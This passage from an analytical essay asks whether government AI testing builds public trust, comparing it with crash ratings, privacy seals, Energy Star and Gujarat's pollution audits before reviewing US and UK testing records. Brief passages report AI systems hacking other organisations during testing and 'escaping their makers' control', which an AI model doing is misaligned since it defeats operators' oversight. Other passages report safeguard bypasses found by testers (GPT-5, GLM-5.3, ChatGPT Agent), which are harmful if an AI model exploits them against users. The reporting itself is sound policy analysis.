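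The boomerang is less certain than the effect of the articles, because the researchers assigned the articles at random but inferred the links between mistrust of the issuer and mistrust of the company from answers to the same questionnaire. A generally suspicious person might score high on both, though the researchers tried to control for this. Every group also saw the seal, so the experiment can't show that a distrusted seal is worse than no seal. The articles accounted for only about 9% of the variation in how much people disbelieved the seal.

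Real users also might not hear the bad news, whereas everyone in those groups had to read a negative article. The researchers modelled these articles partly on a real scandal at TRUSTe, a privacy-seal company. Lins and colleagues recommend that a seal link to a page where users can check that it is genuine and see what the issuer examined. This would also help correct a misunderstanding they mention from an earlier study, in which more than half of consumers wrongly assumed that a seal's issuer approved of the company's business practices.

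### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Vaccines and aircraft change slowly. The Pfizer vaccine that the FDA approved in August 2021 was the same one people had been taking since December 2020, and airlines fly an aircraft type for decades. An AI company can replace its model within months, so any official assessment of it soon goes out of date. Even in aviation, the FAA's failure came when a manufacturer put new software into a familiar product, which AI developers do routinely.

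Regulators and the public also broadly agree on how to measure harm from a vaccine or an aircraft. Kreps and colleagues could tell people that a vaccine was 90% effective and caused severe side effects in one person in a million. AI testers have no comparable figure for the chance that a model will help someone carry out an attack, so their verdicts are harder to explain and to prove wrong. Two crashes within five months exposed the mistake in the MAX's certificate. But if a criminal used a chatbot to plan a cyberattack, investigators might never learn which model helped, and the tester that missed the danger could keep its reputation.

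AI also differs from vaccines and aircraft in who bears the risk. A vaccine's side effects harm the person who takes it, and passengers die when an aircraft crashes, so patients and passengers have a personal reason to care whether regulators approved the product. Most of the dangers that government AI testers look for would harm strangers. A user could believe that a chatbot had failed a bioweapons test and still see no reason to stop using it for email.

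The FDA and the FAA also have powers that the AI testers lack. Nobody could legally sell a COVID-19 vaccine in the United States without the FDA's clearance, and the FAA could keep the MAX on the ground until it was satisfied with the repairs. People who trusted those agencies could rely on them to block unsafe products as well as test them. The American and British AI testers can tell a company what they found, but the company decides whether to release the model.

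## Whether approvals elsewhere changed firms and their rivals

A tester that cannot block a product can still lead its maker to change it if bad results reduce sales. The best example is the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings for how well they protect people.

Before Euro NCAP began, carmakers in Europe had to pass basic legal crash tests, but nobody published the results, so buyers couldn't compare cars. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017) describes the first ratings, published on 4 February 1997, of seven popular small cars. Out of a maximum of four stars, the Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three, four other cars got two, and the top-selling Rover 100 got one.

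Carmakers attacked Euro NCAP's crash tests, saying that no car could get four stars and that cars would have to be built like battering rams to pass, according to The AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017). Five months after the first results, the Volvo S40 got four stars, the only one of 13 family cars to do so, Euro NCAP (1997) reported.

Five months is too short to design a car, so Volvo must already have had a safer one that buyers couldn't recognize. The star ratings helped buyers recognize it before they led to improvements in any car. Volvo used the ratings the same way with its S70, which had three stars. When Euro NCAP added a test in which the car hits a pole, Volvo commissioned one to show the value of an airbag it already fitted as standard, and the S70 rose to four stars.

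The improvement came from Volvo's rivals. Renault's Laguna had received only three stars, and Renault was disappointed and made safety a priority for later models, according to the car magazine Evo. Its new Mégane got four stars. In 2001 the second version of the Laguna got five, after Renault had worked on head protection in side impacts and on seatbelts that put less force on the chest. Matthew Avery, who has worked with Euro NCAP since it began, says in What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* that manufacturers then started to compete for five-star ratings. Rover instead withdrew the Rover 100 soon after its result, because the test had put off so many buyers.

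Much of this history comes from people who ran the programme, and they could not observe what would have happened in Europe without star ratings. But the order of events fits well with the idea that rivals felt pressure. Carmakers called the standard impossible, one of them met it, and others then spent money to catch up.

### Whether the stars saved lives

Global NCAP credits the tests with helping to save more than 78,000 lives. That figure is an estimate of all the car occupant deaths that Europe avoided between 1998 and 2015, and they can't all be attributed to the ratings. The European Union made front and side crash tests compulsory from October 1998. In *Crashing Cars To Save Lives*, Ward, writing as head of Global NCAP, credits those legal standards with halving occupant deaths and saving tens of thousands of lives. The organization has therefore credited both the law and the star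 ratings with saving many of the same lives.

A car that only meets the legal requirements gets no stars in the ratings, according to the Dutch road safety institute SWOV. But a high rating shows only that a car protects dummies well in a laboratory. To find out whether it also protects people on the road, researchers have to compare injuries in similar crashes, such as those in which two cars with different ratings hit each other. A fall in total deaths isn't enough evidence, because roads, speeds and driving habits change too.

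Euro NCAP seems to have stayed strict. *An Update on the Euro NCAP Safety Ratings Program*, by its staff members van Ratingen and Williams, describes it as a non-profit association, independent of the car industry and backed by seven European governments. It has also made the tests harder over time, adding a fifth star and marks for technology that avoids crashes. Without those changes, most cars would eventually have reached the top rating, and buyers would have learned very little from the stars. The industry, having lost the argument, now supports the development of new requirements. Its involvement needs watching because carmakers know what is practical, but they also gain a chance to argue for easier tests.

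### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In 1998, Los Angeles County began grading restaurants on hygiene and displaying the grades on cards. Five years later, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. Their study became central evidence for the idea that publishing information about quality improves it.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the result doesn't hold up with better data and methods. Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history before grading started, so illness was unusually high in the earlier years. It then fell sharply across the region in 1998. When Ho and colleagues analysed neighbouring counties as if they had introduced grades that year, they found the same apparent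 benefit, although none had changed its grading.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a published reply, which found that hospital admissions had still fallen in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California. But the difference was large only against the centre and north of the state, and insignificant against the rest of the south. The southern counties are the fairer comparison because they shared the outbreak. Restaurant chains might have spread the benefit by raising their standards in neighbouring counties too, but the end of the outbreak is a simpler explanation.

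This doesn't prove that the grades failed. A few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, so the number of admissions fluctuates widely, and Ho and colleagues concede that their improved methods could miss even a substantial effect.

There is better evidence that hygiene scores affect customers and restaurants. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with the review website Yelp and the city of San Francisco. Posting the city's scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions by 12% for low-scoring restaurants compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that had received a warning were also less likely to get a second one. The city was already scoring these restaurants, so the change came from showing people the scores while they were choosing where to eat. An AI test report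 on a government website would probably have much less effect than a warning on the page where people sign up for a chatbot.

The Transparency Policy Project reports some evidence that Los Angeles restaurant inspectors became more lenient over time, and cites research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. When a grade affects a restaurant's income, the owner has more reason to argue with the inspector, who may find it easier to give a few extra points.

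### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

The privacy-seal company TRUSTe was once the best-known certifier of websites, and its scandal inspired the articles in the experiment by Lins and colleagues. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined whether sites with TRUSTe's seal deserved more trust than others.

Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. SiteAdvisor's software automatically visited and tested websites. It gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the messages that arrived there. It also installed each site's downloadable programs on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware, which secretly tracks what users do.

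Edelman compared about half a million popular sites. Of the 924 with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's standards, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. One certified site promised free gifts, and a tester who gave it an email address received 485 messages a week. The gap remained when Edelman allowed for each site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

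Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. The TRUSTe seal was easy to get, and dubious websites gained most from it because users would otherwise have hesitated to sign up. Respectable members such as Microsoft and eBay had given the seal a good reputation, and later members could benefit from that reputation until users noticed the difference.

The timing fits this account. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. The 2006 count included less popular sites. But Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour, and some may have changed in the meantime.

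TRUSTe had little financial reason to be strict. It charged up to $7,999 a year for a seal, and Edelman (2006) pointed out that such certifiers earn nothing when they reject an applicant. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from users from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal, and that every successful applicant had to change its policies, practices or website first. This is compatible with Edelman's results, because TRUSTe's rules were mainly about what a site disclosed and didn't limit how much email it sent. A site could therefore follow the rules and still do what users thought the seal ruled out.

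In 2014 TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had promised to recheck its members every year but had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013.

A competing privacy seal, BBBOnLine, did better. Only three of the 287 sites that carried it in Edelman's data were untrustworthy, though these numbers are too small to show that the seal was better than none. BBBOnLine required membership of a local Better Business Bureau, a business-run complaints body, and examined applicants in more detail. But applicants had to wait, and BBBOnLine issued only 631 certificates and later stopped issuing new ones. It put no visible pressure on its laxer competitor, most likely because users couldn't tell which certifier was stricter.

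### A petrol-powered alarm clock

Government labels can be lax too. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy jointly run Energy Star, an American label for products that use little energy. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, set up four fake manufacturers and sought the label for 20 products that didn't exist. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that the programme approved 15, rejected two, and hadn't decided on the other three when the investigation ended.

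One approved product was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Officials confirmed that probably nobody had read the description, because an automated system had passed the energy figures as plausible. Another approved product was an "air cleaner", shown on the fake company's website as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it. The programme approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes.

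Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification. For two of them, a ventilating fan and a light bulb, the programme insisted on confirmation from an outside body it had named, and rejected both. For the third, an air cleaner, officials emailed the fake company to ask whether the product met a safety standard and accepted its assurance. They never answered about the fourth, a string of decorative lights.

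Buyers still trusted the label, and real businesses asked to buy products from two of the fake companies. Federal agencies generally had to buy products with this label or a similar government designation, and many labelled products qualified for tax credits or rebates. All of this made the label more valuable to manufacturers, including dishonest ones. A rule that government offices may buy only approved AI models would make approval more valuable in the same way, so whoever approves the models would need to check them carefully.

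GAO didn't examine the checks made after products went on sale. Some companies tested their competitors' appliances and reported those that used too much energy. Competitors' complaints about LG refrigerators led to an agreement with the Department of Energy on test methods, and the department later ordered LG to remove the label from some models. Rivals with the right equipment can therefore help to keep a label accurate, though only after customers have started to buy. When GAO presented its findings, officials said they were already moving towards independent testing before certification. Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* describes how the programme revised its standards and certification after the embarrassing findings.

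### Auditors who no longer depended on the firms they checked

The strongest evidence on how to keep a checker honest comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories, most of them in textiles.

Since 1996, plants like these had been required to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. The rules limited an auditor to three years in a row at the same plant and let the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and they paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

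The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which ran for two years. They made four changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant could no longer look for a lenient one.
2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
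4. In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the engineers', from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Towards the end, they also secretly repeated readings at plants under the old system. The clearest results are for dust and soot from boilers. The table shows how many readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, where a false reading would attract little attention.

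| Readings just below the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants were over this limit, while the repeat measurements put 59% over it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the rules. The new system cut such false readings by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from a change of auditors.

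The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues trace this to how the regulator punished offenders, which gave the dirtiest plants the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

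The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed, though reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Two years may also be too short to show whether plants would eventually learn to bribe the engineers. And because the reports went to a regulator with power to punish, the results don't show whether customers would have cared.

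### SOC 2, an audit that customers made almost compulsory

Business customers can put pressure on suppliers without a regulator, for example by asking for a SOC 2 audit. These audits are for companies that handle other companies' data, such as online software providers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria, and an independent accounting firm examines whether the company's controls meet them. Every SOC 2 audit covers security, and the company can add other areas, such as privacy. A basic report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a fuller one also tests whether they worked over several months.

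Software companies get this audit because customers such as banks demand it, although no general law requires it. A bank is responsible for its clients' data even when a supplier loses it, but it can't inspect every supplier's security, so it asks for a SOC 2 report before signing a contract. A supplier without one may lose the sale or spend weeks answering security questions. In terms of the earlier two-firm example, buyers who insist on approval make up so much of this market that suppliers can hardly compete without the audit. An audited company also has to show how it manages risks from its own suppliers, so it may ask them for reports too.

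Investors in AI companies also need someone else's judgement. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital. Of these, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

The weakness of SOC 2 is that a company chooses and pays its own auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. Accountants can lose their licences for false reports, and the fuller reports list the tests and any failures, so a careful customer can judge the work. But if customers only check that a report exists, the supplier has a reason to pick the cheapest and least thorough auditor. The spread of SOC 2 is good evidence that large buyers can make an audit hard to avoid, but much weaker evidence that the audit makes data safer.

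### What separated the successes from the failures

The stricter schemes all had someone other than the applicant examine the product or confirm the claims. Euro NCAP crashed the cars itself, and GAO's fake products failed only when officials asked an outside body about them. Energy Star approved the alarm clock without such a check, and the FAA made a more complicated version of the same mistake when it relied on Boeing's description of its software. Public ownership wasn't the deciding feature, since two government agencies ran Energy Star at the time. Fees don't explain everything either. BBBOnLine charged up to $7,000 a year, nearly as much as TRUSTe, and had better members.

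Auditors also need to be checked. Gujarat's auditors had for years faced limits on repeat audits of the same plant and the threat of a ban, but many still invented readings. They became more honest when they no longer needed the plants' approval and knew that engineers might repeat their work. Rules about independence may therefore not be enough to keep private AI auditors honest. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose could go further by assigning auditors to AI companies, paying them from a common fund and repeating some of their tests.

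Accurate results led companies to change their products only when a bad result would hurt them. Rover lost its customers because of a one-star rating, and a plant could lose its electricity because of a very high pollution reading. Carmakers couldn't keep a poor rating private, whereas AI companies usually can when they do poorly in a government test. Grades also helped, because a company with three stars still had a reason to improve, which a simple pass would not have given it.

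Thorough checking is expensive, which is partly why lax schemes grow faster. By 2017 Euro NCAP had spent more than €160 million crash-testing about 1,800 cars, or roughly €89,000 per car, not counting the car itself. Gujarat's new system cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated its benefits at $7,300. TRUSTe had to monitor well over a thousand websites, and Energy Star covered more than 40,000 products. Only a few companies make frontier models, so a government could afford to test each model far more thoroughly than Energy Star examined a refrigerator.

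## The record of United States government testing

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart, UK AISI, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They published accounts of both tests, and UK AISI dates the o1 account to 18 December 2024. NIST, the US institute's parent agency, lists no later full report of this kind on an American model.

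The institute then changed its name twice. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the centre renegotiated its two agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. It published a test of a Chinese model as CAISI on 17 September 2026, but by 12 October it was CAISSI, with "super intelligence" in its title. President Trump prefers that term for AI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November. A tester's name can reassure only people who recognize it, and few people outside the industry are likely to have kept up with three names in a little over two years.

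On 5 May 2026 the centre announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST gave them three purposes: sharing information, "driving voluntary product improvements", and helping the government understand AI capabilities and international competition. A testing programme could achieve all three without telling the public anything. Microsoft expected the work to build public trust, but NIST did not list that as a purpose.

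The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May but didn't name the models it tested. The agreements cover testing before and after release, so some of those models may already have been on sale. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that the centre convenes.

### Repairs that followed a test

Some tests led companies to repair their products. SecureWorld reported that Anthropic patched holes in its safety mechanisms after testing. In September 2025, OpenAI said the centre's testers had found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws could have taken control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

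The OpenAI case is closer to ordinary users' worries than a bioweapons test is, because the attacker could have acted through the user's own accounts. But the two cases don't show how often testing improves a product, since the companies don't have to disclose repairs and have more reason to publicize quick ones than slow ones. Outsiders can't tell how many of the 40 evaluations found a serious problem, or whether a company ever released a model without fixing what the testers found.

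### Published results on Chinese models

The centre has been much more open about Chinese models. NIST's list includes a 2025 report on several DeepSeek models and, since April 2026, assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

The report on GLM-5.2 runs to 21 pages and gives a good idea of what the centre can do. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, and the testers did so. Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026, the centre finished its assessment on 8 July, and CAISI (2026) published a short summary on 17 July. The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), compares the model with American ones. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

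| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on browser software | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

A shopper could easily misread this table. A high score in the bottom row is good for a customer who wants help with software, but a high score in the first two rows means the model could do more damage if misused. Whether such a model is safe to release depends on its safeguards. The testers had also switched off some of the American models' safeguards for these tests.

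The centre tested safeguards separately, this time using the publicly available versions of the American models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But when testers gave it ten tasks that involved building an attack, without saying the purpose was criminal, it never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models tested.

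The testers also checked Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a test that the centre had written and kept private so that no developer could train a model on the answers, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Buyers can't easily make such a check themselves. The centre also gave buyers results on hacking ability and safeguards, subjects on which Z.ai had published none.

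Results can also come quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and a week later the British and US governments published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and it finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers noted that the network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in. Even with these limits, customers had an official finding while the product was still new.

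Confidentiality may explain why the centre publishes so much more about Chinese models. It can download an open-weight model without signing an agreement, so it owes the developer no confidentiality. American companies give it unreleased models and versions with reduced safeguards, and they might stop if the results became public. But the centre is also supposed to track competition with China, and most of the reports it has published show American models ahead. A sceptical reader might wonder whether it would publish a comparison that embarrassed an American company.

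### Whether a bad published result changed anything

The reports on Z.ai are a small test of whether bad publicity makes a developer improve its safeguards. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, four weeks after the centre published its criticism of GLM-5.2. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed the new model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. They wrote that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards".

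The criticism evidently didn't produce strong safeguards, but four weeks is a short time to redesign a model, and Renault took years to catch up with Volvo's crash rating. Z.ai also had less to gain than a carmaker. People who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, as the centre noted, so better safeguards would stop only some misuse. Many of Z.ai's customers may also not care about an American government office's assessment.

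Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and they reported that the same attacks failed against Claude. They also cited the centre's assessment of GLM-5.3, which they could do only because the centre had published it. An American company thus used a government test to support its case against a rival, which is roughly how supporters of testing expect competition to work.

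The statement in ABC News that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is fair as a description of test results in autumn 2026, but too broad for the centre's work as a whole. Members of Congress began asking in August why its reports on AI systems had stopped, but the GLM-5.3 assessment appeared on 17 September and guidance followed in October. The newest item on the list, from 24 November, is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring how much a model helps people with a task, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The list shows no new test results for any model after 17 September.

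### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House became more directly involved in testing through its June 2026 executive order, which led to a voluntary framework for testing models before their wider release. The tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported on 4 August that officials had finished the framework on time and were discussing next steps.

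In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) describes disclosures that summer that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked other organizations' computers during testing. Taylor, who says he established CAISI and now runs an AI company, concluded that powerful systems need regular checks against safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". The framework the White House had just completed was neither public nor interpretable to people outside the government and the companies.

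Most of what outsiders know about the document comes from a lawsuit. On 7 August, the non-profit group Protect Democracy requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to federal records unless an exemption applies. Allen (2026) announced on 2 September, in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, that the group was suing to enforce the request. In its complaint, the group accused the administration of running a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

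The government's first response was quick but not very informative. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes 132 pages, almost entirely blanked out, that the administration had released by 15 September. They showed little except that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ethan Klein, the US Chief Technology Officer, had taken part in the discussions. Marcus, who in 2023 had asked the Senate for a safety review of AI, objected to the secrecy but not to government testing.

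Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework, the legal authority behind it, the identity of the "trusted partners" it mentions, and the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, refused to release any of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the office withheld 60 pages and that officials said they couldn't separate out any part for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the office refused despite an agreement between the two sides in September.

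The refusal came with a list of the withheld records, which shows that the framework is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July 2026. The government cited three exemptions to withhold it. They protect classified national security information, information that a different law keeps secret, and privileged internal communications, such as legal advice and debate before a decision.

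These legal grounds don't explain what harm publication would do. Secrecy makes sense for the test questions, since a developer could train a model to pass a known test and a criminal could learn which attacks the government fears most. It makes less sense for the rules on who takes part and under what authority. The exemption for internal communications is the hardest to understand, because officials had said the framework was complete, and companies would presumably need to know its terms to follow it.

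Because the terms are secret, it is also impossible to tell whether "regulatory regime" is a fair description. The June order rules out compulsory licensing, and a company may in theory decline to take part, but one that sells to the government might feel unable to refuse, or might hold back a model after an official expressed concern. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that keeping the terms among a few powerful people was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". Her argument doesn't depend on anyone having abused the framework. If an official favoured one company, its competitors and the public would have no published rule to compare the decision with.

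### Self-policing and proposals for a law

In September 2026, after more reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" as part of a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance. Self-policing also lacks the outside check that the stricter schemes in other industries shared.

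A month later, the testing centre, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency jointly issued some detailed advice for the companies, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). It covers cases in which an AI system takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. Its ten practices include securing the tools that monitor the system, shutting down unwanted activity, notifying the government and informing the public.

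The guidance is also voluntary, but it could make self-policing easier to check. A journalist or business customer could ask a company whether it follows all ten practices and whether it told the government about its last incident. Informing the public matters most for trust, because a company could follow the other nine practices without the public knowing.

Congress could replace these voluntary arrangements with a law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A developer that released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024 would have given the existing institute a permanent basis in law but kept its work with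 companies voluntary. Neither bill has become law.

One of the two bills would make testing compulsory, so a company with a dangerous model could not opt out. The other would give the centre a permanent legal basis. That would not stop companies from opting out, but it would make it harder for a new administration to rename the centre, change its purpose or close it. Neither change would reassure users unless the law also required the testers to publish something.

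### Money and independence

The centre receives $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That would be $2 million for each of the five American developers, but the money also has to cover guidelines, standards work and tests of Chinese models. The centre has still completed dozens of evaluations, though their depth is harder to judge. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

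The centre has also lacked steady leadership. Chris Fall replaced the director who lasted only days in April 2026, and NIST quoted him as director when it announced the May agreements. ABC News reported that Fall resigned after a few months and that the head of NIST had since also served as the centre's acting director. Companies negotiating over access and scientists deciding whether to join the staff would want to know who will be in charge next year.

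Two reports, both based on unnamed sources, describe closer White House oversight of the centre. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts differ on how formal the arrangement is.

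Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Prominence could help because the centre can't block a release. Its findings matter only if a company or someone powerful acts on them, and a warning from the White House is harder to ignore than one from an office inside NIST. The White House can also get agencies to work together, and the centre's best source of extra expertise may be the intelligence agencies. As of the November report, though, supporters were still only hoping for the extra funding.

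Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, or let politics shape decisions about cyberattacks and bioweapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in these jobs. The critics haven't pointed to a finding that anyone changed. But neither they nor users can see inside the centre, so users have to judge its tests by who is in charge. Cairncross's office refused to release the testing framework, which won't encourage people to expect openness from the centre.

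The COVID-19 vaccine experiments showed that people can lose confidence in an approval that looks political. Closer ties to President Trump could improve the testing but also make many Democrats less willing to believe the results.

### What an ordinary user could find out

Someone who pays for ChatGPT or Claude may want to know whether the government tested the version they use. They could quickly learn that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreements with the centre, but they would not find an official list of the models it has tested. The company might mention a government test in its system card, which reports the tests run on a released model, but the user would be relying on the company's account.

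Finding the result would be even harder. The full reports on o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and both companies have since released many newer models. A determined reader could find scores for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the report on GLM-5.2, but would need some technical knowledge to see that a high score for hacking isn't a recommendation. American testing therefore fails at the third step from testing to trust, where users learn the verdict. Most American models have no public verdict, so the record can't show whether a verdict would change what people use.

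Government testing gives much more help to someone choosing a Chinese open-weight model than to someone choosing an American model, because a recent official report names the Chinese product, compares it with others and criticizes its safeguards. This is an odd outcome for a programme that American companies joined partly to build trust in their own products.

Large buyers may have better access to test results than the public. NIST lists an agreement between the centre and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, to support the evaluation of AI models at the buying stage for USAi, a government AI service. If federal buyers turned down models that did badly, developers would have a commercial reason to do well even if the public never saw the results. But NIST describes only support for evaluation, which doesn't establish that a company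 would lose a sale over a bad result.

The centre could tell the public more without breaking its promises to companies. Developers have good reasons to keep tests of unreleased models private, and they could withdraw from a voluntary scheme that embarrassed them. But once a model is on sale, the centre can test it through the paid access available to any business, as it did with American models for its comparison with GLM-5.2. It could then publish a short report on each new American model's safeguards, in the form it already uses for Chinese models.

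## Government testing in Britain and China

Britain's AISI already publishes test results on some named American models, but it has no more power over a release than its American counterpart. In China, a company has to put a public chatbot through a security assessment and register it before launch.

### What AISI publishes and what developers do with it

AISI says its funding is £66 million a year, and Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

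In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI also tests whether models will misbehave when they have the chance. Its *Investigating models for misalignment* covers tests of this kind on Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. AISI calls such tests "still nascent".

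Developers also quote AISI in their system cards. In the card for GPT-5, published with the model in August 2025, OpenAI said that AISI had found several ways around the model's refusals, one of which got past every layer of protection. OpenAI added that it was patching that one, and that anyone building such an attack would have triggered enough warnings to lose their account. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, but the disclosure also means that it released the model before finishing the patch.

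AISI's tests have led to fixes, but there is no well-documented case of a test causing a company to delay or cancel a release. Such cases may have gone unreported, because AISI gives its feedback in private and companies rarely have to explain why they postpone a launch.

A fix made for one AI model can still be useful after that model is replaced. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a model the company began releasing on 3 September 2026, says that it retests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. The overview also cites "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" as evidence that Astra resists misuse better than its predecessor. Readers can't judge that claim without knowing who the external testers were and what they found.

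### A test that reached real people

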